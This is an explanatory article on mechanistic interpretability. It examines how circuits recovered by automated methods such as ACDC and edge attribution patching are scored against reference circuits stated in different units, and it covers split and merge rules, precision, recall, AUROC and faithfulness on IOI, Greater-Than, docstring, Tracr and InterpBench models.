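# Scoring recovered circuits against reference circuits stated at a different level of detail

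## Circuits, reference circuits and the units they are stated in

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right person's name. Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand. They later developed automated search methods and needed a way to check whether a search had found the right parts. The usual check compares the circuit a method returns (the recovered circuit) with one the testers take as correct (the reference circuit).

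A recovered circuit and its reference circuit often differ in granularity, the size of the units used to describe them. The reference may list attention heads while the method returns connections, single neurons or directions in a vector space. Researchers must therefore define a match before they can count matches, and the definition they choose affects the score.

### The parts of a transformer

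Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to the stream, a component in layer 9 can still read what a component wrote in layer 2, unless something in between has cancelled it. Circuit diagrams therefore include direct connections between layers that are far apart.

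An attention layer, one of the two types of layer, contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream separately. A head moves information from one token position to another using three inputs: a query, computed at the position that receives the information, and a key and a value, computed at each position that might supply it. The fit between query and key determines how strongly the head attends to a position, and the value determines what it copies from there. An earlier component can act on a head through any of these inputs, changing where the head attends through the query or key, or what it copies through the value.

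The other type of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Its units are neurons, each of which outputs a single number. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

The architecture supplies heads and neurons, but researchers also define other units. A subspace is a set of directions inside an activation vector, smaller than the whole vector, and one vector can hold several variables in different subspaces. A dictionary feature is a single direction learned by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, but *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) cautions that good reconstruction does not imply that these are the network's own natural features.

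Circuits can also be divided by token position, since the same head runs at every position and may do different jobs at each. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe a head with two functions at two positions in a small model that completes Python documentation. Their search could not separate the two functions because it ignored positions to save time.

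### Nodes, edges and interventions

To search for a circuit, researchers first represent the network as a graph. Each node is a unit of the network, and each edge connects one node's output to another's input. Researchers choose which units to use as nodes. GPT-2 small, a heavily studied language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in all. Conmy and colleagues gave each head separate query, key and value nodes and included the MLPs, which produced a graph with 32,923 edges.

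Ablation tests whether a unit matters by replacing its activation with a value that lacks the information relevant to the task. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average over some set of inputs, or its value on a different input (resampling). The general technique is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on a prompt without the relevant signal, and a patched run that repeats one of these with one component's activation taken from the other. Putting a corrupt value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting a clean value into a corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient. Researchers can also patch a single edge, so that only one receiving node gets the replacement and the others read the original.

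Automated searches build on these operations. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced by Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output and tries removing each edge in turn. If the removal shifts the model's output distribution by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out permanently, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

### A reference from human analysis: indirect object identification

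The best-known reference circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary". That name is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues started at the output, traced influence backwards with patching experiments and identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups by role. A label such as 9.6 below means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

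| Role group | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (the subject, S) |
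| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over copying when the name movers are out of action |

Some of these roles are supported by direct evidence. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through each head's output weights and counted how often the same name appeared among the top five predictions. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carry two separable signals: which name is repeated and where it first occurred. The positional signal had more than twice the effect of the other. A reference circuit that lists whole heads has no separate entries for these signals.

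Other parts of the circuit are less firmly established. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They included the eight strongest of these heads as backups, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary. They also left the MLPs out of the analysis, although knocking out every MLP after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. Conmy and colleagues, who used this circuit as a reference, warned that human-made references probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is still no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

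### References built by design

One way around this is to write the algorithm first and build the network from it, so that the program specifies the circuit and nobody has to infer it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformers can do. Operations that act on each position separately become MLP blocks, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. The compiler then assigns the blocks to layers and gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP layer marks each "x" and a single attention head averages the marks.

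However, compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share dimensions, so a search method may do well on them only because of these properties. Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to address this problem. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Their training method, strict interchange intervention training, pairs each node of the known program with a component of a new network. It swaps activations between inputs in both the program and the network, and penalises the network when the two outputs then differ. It also swaps activations in the network's unpaired components and penalises any change in output, which discourages the network from computing part of its output outside the intended circuit.

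The resulting models have weights much closer to those of ordinary trained models, but they are still tiny, and each performs a single task. Components outside the reference circuits have no effect under mean ablation but do have some under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues read this as either a sign that the circuits are not entirely true or further evidence against zero ablation. The reference circuits are also coarse. Their nodes are whole heads and MLPs, and in the IOI model each node corresponds to an entire layer. A method that returns subspaces or dictionary features therefore can't be scored against them at its own level of detail.

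### Measuring a match

Suppose a small network has eight edges, three of which are in the reference circuit. A method ranks all eight by importance, and the reference edges come first, second and fourth. If the method returns its top two edges, both are correct. Precision, the share of recovered units that are in the reference, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of reference units that the method recovered, is 2/3. If it returns the top four, recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 3/4.

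AUROC does not depend on where the method stops. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate (another name for recall) against the false-positive rate (the share of non-reference units that the method wrongly includes) as the threshold varies. For a full ranking like this one, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-reference edge. The method orders 14 of the 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 14/15, or about 0.93. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

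In one run on the IOI task, ACDC returned nine heads, all of which were among the 26 in the reference, so its precision was 1 but its recall was 9/26, or 0.35. Conmy and colleagues counted the run as a success because the nine heads are enough to do the task.

AUROC also depends on which values the search substitutes when it ablates an edge. On a compiled Tracr model that reverses lists, where the reference circuit is not in dispute, ACDC's edge AUROC was 0.2 when it substituted activations from other inputs and 1.0 when it substituted zeros.

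Faithfulness needs no reference at all. It measures how closely the model's output survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two competing answers. N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If these three give 4.0, 3.4 and 1.0, then f = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. Wang and colleagues used a plainer version, the absolute gap between full model and circuit. Their 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance.

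Faithfulness can rise as the circuit gets less complete. Without the two negative name movers, the IOI circuit reaches a logit difference of 4.07, well above the full model's. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness over circuits of many sizes and report both the area under the curve, which rewards such an overshoot, and the area between the curve and 1, which penalises it. Wang and colleagues also tried a circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. It fell short of the full model by only 0.1, a smaller gap than the 26-head circuit left, though its recall against that circuit is 0.5. It did worse on their completeness test, in which they knocked out further heads in both circuit and model and checked whether the two still agreed.

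The score also varies with the experimental set-up. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often gave significantly different scores. For example, after Conmy and colleagues had rewritten the IOI circuit as edges and tested it on a single sentence template, it kept 3.24 of a logit difference of 4.11, or 79%.

### Different units and partly right answers

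All of these scores except faithfulness assume that the two circuits use the same units, and often they do not. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from different versions of one transformer trained on simple proofs. The circuits overlapped heavily when compared as sets of attention heads, but little when compared as groups of connections, sometimes close to a random baseline. Even the overlap in heads fell sharply once the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Faithfulness also depends on whether a circuit is defined by its nodes or its edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of a selected node, instead of only the edges that the search had chosen, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

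This mismatch is now routine for IOI. The reference circuit is a list of 26 attention heads, while newer work such as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the same task in GPT-2 small using dictionary features. The list doesn't determine which features should count as hits, or how to count them when several seem to match one head.

The other problem is that a method can locate a circuit correctly but misdescribe what its components do. A circuit claim usually covers both where a computation happens and what each component contributes, though published role labels are themselves open to doubt. Precision, recall and AUROC check only the location, so a method that returned head 9.9 and described it as a detector of repeated names would get the same score as one that correctly described it as a name mover. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic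 Interpretability?* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can identify the role of every component when given the location of each circuit. Its benchmark is built on InterpBench and covers 84 circuits and 163 components.

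## Splitting a coarse reference into finer units

Researchers often publish a circuit as a diagram, with a box for each group of attention heads that share a role and arrows between the boxes. The diagram rarely shows which head in one box feeds which head in the next. Search methods such as ACDC return individual edges, so testers need a split rule, which divides each coarse unit of the reference into several finer ones. The rule adds detail missing from the diagram, and that detail affects the method's score.

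### From role groups to edges

The practice goes back to Conmy and colleagues, who treated circuit discovery as a problem of classifying each edge in the model as inside or outside the reference circuit. They therefore needed edge lists for circuits that nobody had published in that form.

For IOI, Conmy and colleagues started from Wang and colleagues' diagram of role groups. Wherever an arrow ran from one group to another, they joined every head in the first group to every head in the second. For example, the four S-inhibition heads feed the three name movers, so that arrow becomes 12 pairs of heads. Some arrows enter a head through its query, which gives one edge per pair, and others enter through its key and value together, which gives two. Conmy and colleagues also added all the connections between the MLPs and these heads, although Wang and colleagues' circuit lists only attention heads.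 The result has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the model's 32,923.

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien published a circuit for it in 2023. Conmy and colleagues again joined groups member by member. Within each group, they chose to include links between MLPs, so the group of MLPs 8 to 11 contributes six edges of its own, but left out links between attention heads.

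It was harder to decide how to treat certain middle-layer heads, whose queries read from all the earlier layers in the original circuit. Those connections would have made up more than half of the reference, so Conmy and colleagues compromised by keeping only the ones from early MLPs, which brought the reference to 262 edges. If a method returns one of the omitted connections, it therefore counts as a false positive even though the original circuit contains it.

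The docstring circuit, from a four-layer attention-only model that completes Python documentation, exists in two versions. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who found it, tested eight heads with all their connections, which amounts to 464 of the model's 1,377 edges. They also described the connections they thought mattered most, but had no software for testing single edges. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt this narrower circuit from the description. It has 37 edges (39 in another passage of their paper) and omits two of the eight heads, which turned out to be irrelevant on docstring prompts. A method that returned exactly those 37 edges would have a recall of 1 against the narrow version and at most 37/464, or about 0.08, against the broad one.

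Conmy and colleagues ran both versions as circuits and compared them with circuits that ACDC found. In the table below, KL divergence measures how far the circuit's output distribution is from the full model's, and zero means the two are identical. A negative logit difference means the circuit, on average, gives a wrong variable name a higher logit than the right one.

| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
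|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Narrow reference | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles the narrow reference and performs about as badly. Its 258-edge circuit does the task much better, but at least 221 of those edges count as false positives. So on this task, a method can lose precision by returning edges that the model needs. The Greater-Than reference matches its model's performance more closely. It gives valid years a 72-point lead in probability over invalid ones, compared with 84 points for the full GPT-2 small.

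### What the split does to the score

Suppose that three heads feed four others, as the duplicate token heads feed the S-inhibition heads in IOI, and count one edge per pair. The split rule lists 3 × 4 = 12 edges. If the model uses only five of them and a method returns exactly those five, the method's precision is 5/5 = 1, but its recall is 5/12, or 0.42, even though it found every edge the model uses.

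A group-level rule, which checks only whether the method linked the two groups, gives a recall of 1, but it would give the same recall to a method that found just one of the five edges. Under the split rule, a method must return all 12 edges, including the seven that do nothing, to get a perfect score.

AUROC suffers too. Let u be the share of reference edges that the model really uses. An ideal method ranks those edges first and has no reason to prefer the remaining reference edges to any other unused edge, so it orders them at random. Its expected AUROC is

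u + (1 − u)/2 = (1 + u)/2

which for u = 5/12 is about 0.71. A score of 0.71 could therefore come from a perfect method with a padded reference or from a mediocre method with an exact one. Nobody knows u for the published language-model circuits.

ACDC's recall on Greater-Than also differs between levels. One run returned 68 edges, all of them in the reference, and Conmy and colleagues report that these covered all five types of component in the original circuit. Recall is therefore 5/5 by component type but 68/262, or 0.26, by edge. On IOI, a run with a very low threshold returned 443 edges, so its recall by edge could be at most 443/1,041, or 0.43. The actual recall was lower because several of those edges involved heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

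ACDC misses real components, so these low figures don't prove that the references are padded. For instance, when two heads can each do the same job alone, ACDC tends to keep only one. Conmy and colleagues also scored whole nodes, partly because some of the methods they compared with ACDC select nodes rather than edges.

### Converting the same circuits again

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converted the published circuits for the same three tasks and got different totals. The last column of the table shows the highest recall a method could reach against the 2023 list if it returned the 2026 list exactly.

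| Task | Edges in Conmy and colleagues | Edges in Geng and colleagues | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 963 | 0.93 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 235 | 0.90 |
| Docstring | 37 | 24 | 0.65 |

Both sets of lists are based on the same analyses of the same models, so the gaps come from the conversion. For IOI and Greater-Than, the gaps are small compared with the usual differences between search methods. For docstring, the choice of list alone could reduce a method's recall by a third, so a paper that reports recall on "the docstring circuit" needs to specify which edge list it used.

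The reference's edge count also determines the size of the recovered circuits in this study. Geng and colleagues were testing whether the better of two circuits gets the better faithfulness score (often it does not). To make the comparison fair, they required every search method to return exactly as many edges as the reference has, and all 1,680 circuits in their experiment met that condition. If the reference lists fewer edges, every method must therefore return a smaller circuit, whatever the size of the model's real mechanism.

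The docstring list again looks too short. The 24-edge reference, run as a circuit, matches the full model's answer on only 34% of new prompts, compared with 99% for the IOI reference. Three of the four search methods averaged slightly better than the docstring reference at the same size. These results agree with the negative logit difference in the 2023 results, although the two papers used different edge lists and measures.

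Geng and colleagues did not split a fourth circuit, which predicts the letters of an acronym, into units finer than its eight heads. They caution that a head in one task and an edge in another are different units, so averaging recall across such tasks would mix two scales.

### Keeping the behaviour of the original

A conversion can also leave out too much. InterpBench, the collection of small transformers with built-in circuits, runs a circuit by nodes, keeping the outputs of the heads and MLPs in the circuit and replacing all others. Anything a retained head writes to the residual stream therefore reaches every later component. The benchmark also supplies a graph of the intended program, which lists far fewer connections than the node-level run leaves in place.

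Copying only the listed edges into an edge-based evaluator changes the computation. Suppose heads A and B are both in the circuit and B comes later, but the graph lists no edge between them. B reads A's real output when the evaluator runs the circuit by nodes, but gets a replacement value when it runs the circuit by listed edges, and this may change B's output.

Geng and colleagues avoid this by keeping every outgoing edge of every retained node, starting from the input embedding. Across the ten InterpBench models in the study, this expands the reference graphs from between 9 and 30 listed edges to between 72 and 587. In the largest model, task 113, the count rises from 30 to 587.

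They then checked each conversion by running the node version and the edge version on two sets of 100 prompts, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, then with averages, and then with zeros. The two versions gave the same answer at every scored position, and their logits never differed by more than 8 × 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. The researchers left out one task, ioi_next_token, because they had not resolved its conversion.

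This check is stricter than any available for the human-made circuits, where the original is a diagram and there is often no executable version to compare with. However, it shows only that the two versions compute the same thing on those prompts, not that the model uses all 587 edges. Some of those edges run from a retained head into a component outside the circuit, and they cannot affect the output because the evaluator replaces everything that component sends on.

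The converted reference is therefore well suited to running a circuit but not to measuring recall. A method that returned exactly the 30 listed edges of task 113 would have a recall of at most 30/587, or about 0.05. Geng and colleagues compare circuits by behaviour instead, but anyone who used their edge lists to compute precision and recall would get misleading numbers.

### A reference unit as large as a layer

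In most InterpBench models, the reference circuit specifies individual heads. Gupta and colleagues paired each head in the original program with one randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP with the MLP in the same layer. The intended circuit for the IOI model is a chain of three heads: a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover. For this model, however, they mapped the variable that each head computes to an entire layer of a network that has six layers with four heads each.

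The mapping treats the layer as one unit, so it does not specify which of the four heads should carry the variable. One head might carry it alone, or all four might share it. A split rule that lists all four would give a recall of 1/4 to a method that correctly found the only head carrying the variable. Listing one head would require someone to identify it, for example by patching the heads separately. The reference would then depend on human analysis again, which building the circuit by design was meant to avoid.

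Scoring this model only by layers is the safe choice. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future models with finer mappings, such as to subspaces, so that testers could evaluate finer-grained methods directly.

### Splitting by token position

A reference can also be too coarse about where in the sentence a component acts. Heimersheim and Janiak could distinguish the two functions of head 1.4 in the docstring circuit because they recorded each head's output separately at every token position. In the graph that Conmy and colleagues used, the head is a single node. The edges for both functions meet at that node, so the graph also contains paths that enter through one function's edges and leave through the other's, which the model may never use. A method that found only one of the two functions would still get full credit for the head.

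Conmy and colleagues separated token positions when they studied how GPT-2 small picks "he" or "she" after prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't". They gave five chosen tokens their own nodes and grouped the rest. The layer 7 MLP at the word "is" had more incoming connections than any other node in the circuit, and a graph that didn't separate positions could not have located that effect.

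*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses two small examples to show that ignoring position also distorts the search. If an edge has an effect of 100 at one position and −100 at another, the effects sum to 0, and the edge ranks below one with effects of 1 and 3. The search therefore misses an important edge, which lowers recall. In the second example, an edge with an effect of 2 at one position and 0 at the other ranks below an edge with an effect of 1.5 at both. The search then favours edges with small effects at every position over an edge with the largest effect at one position, which lowers precision.

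To see how often this happens, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI in different ways. Letting positive and negative effects cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, and the second distortion changed 17.5%. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets of the data changed less than 4%.

Their own method extends edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation that estimates every edge's effect from gradients. For an edge from node u to node v, EAP computes

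g ≈ (z*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

where zᵤ is u's output on the original prompt, z*ᵤ is its output on an altered prompt, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the performance measure M with respect to v's input. This works only if u and v are at the same position, because information moves between positions only inside attention heads. For an edge that crosses positions, the new method recomputes the head's output with a single query, key or value vector replaced, and multiplies the change by the gradient of M with respect to that output.

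*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports that GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on an average IOI prompt when positions are separate, 18 times as many as in the position-blind graph. Copying each of the 1,041 reference edges to every position would therefore greatly inflate the IOI reference. Wang and colleagues' original analysis is a better starting point because it distinguished five token roles, such as the indirect object and the second mention of the subject, which the position-blind edge list leaves out.

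Real prompts differ in length, so the fifth token in one may have nothing to do with the fifth token in another. Haklay and colleagues deal with this by writing a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt in the dataset shares. In a Greater-Than prompt, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the span labelled as the subject, although one is longer. The method then works in three steps:

1. It scores every edge between individual tokens.
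2. It adds up the scores of all the token-level edges that run between the same two components and the same two spans, and averages the totals over the dataset.
3. It builds a circuit out of these span-level edges.

To test the circuit on a particular prompt, the researchers convert it back by replacing each span-level edge with all the token-level edges it covers. The same all-pairs rule, applied to heads instead of tokens, produced the 1,041 edges for IOI. If only one token in a three-token span matters, the converted circuit still includes all three. Effects of opposite sign can still cancel within a span.

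The choice of spans affects how faithful the recovered circuits are. Haklay and colleagues compared schemas written by people with schemas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Greater-Than, the human schema divided the first year into its first two digits and its last two, the division that matters for the task. Claude, working from the prompts alone, put all four digits in one span, and the small circuits found with that schema were less faithful. When the researchers also showed Claude which tokens most influenced GPT-2 small, it divided the year as the human schema did, and the difference in faithfulness largely disappeared.

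Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than position-blind ones on all three tasks in the study, and with several orders of magnitude fewer on Greater-Than. This is good evidence that much of a position-blind circuit is unnecessary. The evidence on precision and recall is less direct, because Haklay and colleagues judged their circuits by size and faithfulness and did not compare them edge by edge with a reference.

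Such a comparison would need a reference split into the same spans, and no standard schema exists for doing this. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. In IOI prompts, the indirect object sometimes comes before the subject and sometimes after it, so the researchers divided the dataset in two and wrote a schema for each half. A single schema could cover both halves only if it put both names in one span, and the resulting circuit would not distinguish the name the model should output from the name it should suppress.

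## Merging fine-grained results into coarser units

A method can also return smaller units than the reference lists. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a compiled Tracr model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens. The model's reference circuit has ten edges between whole components, but in one experiment they ran ACDC on individual neurons and single dimensions of the residual stream. They report that ACDC kept only units that the model uses, which they could check because the model is small enough to inspect state by state. GPT-2 small is too large to check this way, so testers need a rule for merging several fine units into one coarse unit that they can compare with the reference.

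### Four merge rules

Each attention head in GPT-2 small computes a vector of 64 numbers, or channels, at every token position before it writes to the residual stream. Suppose the reference lists a head and a method returns 6 of its 64 channels. The merge rule determines whether this counts as finding the head.

| Merge rule | Credit for 6 of 64 channels | Error the rule hides |
|---|---|---|
| Any part: one channel is enough | 1 | The method may have missed nearly all of the head |
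| All parts: every channel is required | 0 | A near-complete answer scores the same as a complete miss |
| Threshold share: a minimum percentage is required | 1 with a 5% threshold, 0 with a 10% threshold | Answers just above and far above the threshold score the same |
| Proportional share: credit equals the fraction found | 0.094 | A channel that does nothing earns as much as one that does all the work |

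The rules also differ in how they treat components outside the reference. Suppose the method returns two more channels, from a head outside the reference. Under the any-part rule, both heads count as recovered, so precision is 1/2. With a 5% threshold, which requires at least four channels, only the first head counts, so precision is 1. The proportional rule gives a precision of 6/8. Under the all-parts rule, neither head counts as recovered, so precision is undefined.

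A method can exploit each rule. Under the any-part rule, a method that returned one channel from each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would have a recall of 1 against the IOI reference, and only its precision of 26/144, or 0.18, would reveal the problem. Under the all-parts rule, a method could return 63 channels of every head outside the reference without losing any precision. Under the proportional rule, a method receives the same total credit for returning 6 channels from each of ten reference heads as for returning 60 channels from one.

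None of the four rules depends on which channels the method returned. The proportional rule gives the method less than a tenth of the credit even if its answer is perfect because the head performs its function through exactly those six channels. The any-part rule gives full credit even if the six channels are irrelevant. To tell these cases apart, testers would have to ablate the other 58 channels and check whether the head still performs its function.

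### One size scale for nodes, edges and neurons

Merge rules also matter for measuring a circuit's size. MIB runs each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network, and compares their faithfulness. For this to be fair, a circuit of 50 edges and a circuit of 50 neurons need sizes on the same scale. Mueller and colleagues use a form of the proportional rule that they call the weighted edge count. (They use "neuron" for any single dimension of a component's activation vector, not only for the units of an MLP.)

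The count rests on two assumptions. The first is that keeping a node amounts to keeping all of its outgoing edges. The second is that each of the node's neurons accounts for an equal share of every outgoing edge. If a module has d neurons and e outgoing edges, and the circuit keeps n of the neurons, the module therefore adds e × n/d to the circuit's size. With 96 of 768 dimensions and 10 outgoing edges, that is

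10 × 96/768 = 1.25 edges.

For a whole circuit C, the size is

|C| = Σ |Nᵤ ∩ N_C| / |Nᵤ|

where the sum runs over all edges (u, v) in the circuit, Nᵤ is the set of neurons in module u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. When a circuit keeps every neuron of its modules, each fraction is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary number of edges. Mueller and colleagues then divide by the number of edges in the network. In a network with 1,000 edges, the 96 dimensions would come to 0.125%, slightly too large for a circuit at the 0.1% size.

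A circuit that kept all 768 dimensions but sent them along only one of the ten edges would have a size of 1. On this scale, sending an eighth of a vector along ten edges counts as slightly more than sending the whole vector along one. This weighting of dimensions against edges is a convention that nothing in the network determines.

The first assumption also makes early components count for many more edges than late ones. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, because it feeds the queries, keys and values of 132 later heads, as well as 12 MLPs and the output. A head in the last layer has two, to the last MLP and the output. A single dimension of the early head therefore counts for about 200 times as many edges as one of the late head.

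The scale would be harder to apply to dictionary features, because researchers choose how many features a dictionary has. A dictionary of 24,576 features is 32 times the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream. With that dictionary, 96 features in a module with 10 outgoing edges would count as 0.04 edges instead of 1.25. Doubling the dictionary size would halve the count, even if the circuit did the same thing.

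### How node circuits fare in MIB

A whole module is often too big for the smaller circuit sizes in the MIB benchmark. In GPT-2 small, a circuit at the 0.1% size can have about 32 edges, and one first-layer head would exceed even the 1% size. A method that could select only whole modules would leave several of its smallest circuits empty. Mueller and colleagues therefore run their node method on neurons at all sizes, so the "node" results in MIB are neuron results.

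That method, node attribution patching (NAP), is the node-level counterpart of EAP, which uses gradients to search for edges. Both have a variant with integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the altered activation and the original one. EAP-IG-inputs interpolates only the input embeddings, while EAP-IG-activations interpolates the activations at each layer separately.

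The table gives two of MIB's measures. AUROC comes from a small InterpBench-style transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. The distance comes from GPT-2 small on IOI. It is the area between a method's faithfulness curve and 1, and lower is better.

| Method | Units it scores | AUROC over edges | Distance on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
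| NAP | Neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| NAP-IG | Neurons | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| EAP | Edges | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Edges | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-activations | Edges | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Exact edge patching | Edges | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Mueller and colleagues think node circuits do badly because adding a node adds many edges, so these circuits can't be as sparse as edge circuits. That could explain the distances, which depend on circuit size, but not the AUROC figures, which depend only on how a method ranks the edges. The AUROC is more likely low because a node's score can't distinguish between the edges that leave it.

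The AUROC column comes from a single small model, and it doesn't show that edge methods always recover the reference better. Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each edge instead of estimating it, scored below chance on that model, though it had the best distance on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method may have done worse because it is slow and so was run on fewer examples, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

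Node circuits scored higher than edge circuits in one part of the benchmark, a multiple-choice task in which the prompt contains the answer to a question about an object's colour. By the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, NAP-IG scored 1.71 on Gemma-2 2B and 1.87 on Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 1.64 and 1.05 for the best edge method. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so the NAP-IG circuits outperformed the model they came from. On the distance measure, which penalises this and where lower is better, NAP-IG scored 0.33 on the same task in Llama, compared with 0.09 for EAP.

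### Do all dimensions of a module matter equally?

The second assumption behind the weighted edge count can be tested with a method that prunes both modules and the neurons inside them. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, introduced one that searches several levels in a single run. It attaches a mask m, a number between 0 and 1, to each attention block, MLP block, head and neuron, and computes each unit's output as

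m × (clean activation) + (1 − m) × (corrupt activation).

Training adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's and its answers correct, while a penalty pushes as many masks as possible towards 0. Haider and colleagues then round every mask to 0 or 1. If a block or head has a mask of 0, they also remove everything inside that block or head.

The method's published pruning rates for GPT-2 let us calculate how much of each surviving module it kept. An MLP has two layers of weights, one that produces its internal neurons and a second that writes the result to the residual stream.

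| Task | Heads kept | Neurons kept in surviving heads | MLPs kept | First-layer neurons kept in surviving MLPs | Second-layer neurons kept in surviving MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 24% | 65% | 50% | 53% | 80% |
| Gendered pronouns | 22% | 61% | 25% | 36% | 55% |
| Greater-Than | 6% | 77% | 50% | 18% | 33% |

The Greater-Than results suggest that some dimensions of a module matter more than others. The method removed 82% of the first-layer neurons in the MLPs it kept, which would have done comparable damage to their function if all dimensions mattered equally, but the circuit still answered 99% of the test prompts correctly. The KL divergence between its output distribution and the full model's was 0.048, close to the 0.044 for Edge Pruning, which masks edges and left every MLP whole. The evidence from IOI is weaker. The pruned circuit's KL divergence there was 0.466, compared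 with 0.169 for Edge Pruning, so some of the removed neurons probably did affect the output.

The assumption is therefore a poor guide to what a module's neurons contribute, at least in MLPs. Under the proportional rule, a method that found exactly the 18% of neurons that Greater-Than needs would get 0.18 credit for the module, and so would a method that returned a different 18%. The weighted edge count is less vulnerable to this problem when used as a measure of size, because it only has to measure how much of the network a circuit uses. The faithfulness test then shows whether those are the right parts.

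### Converting between levels to compare methods

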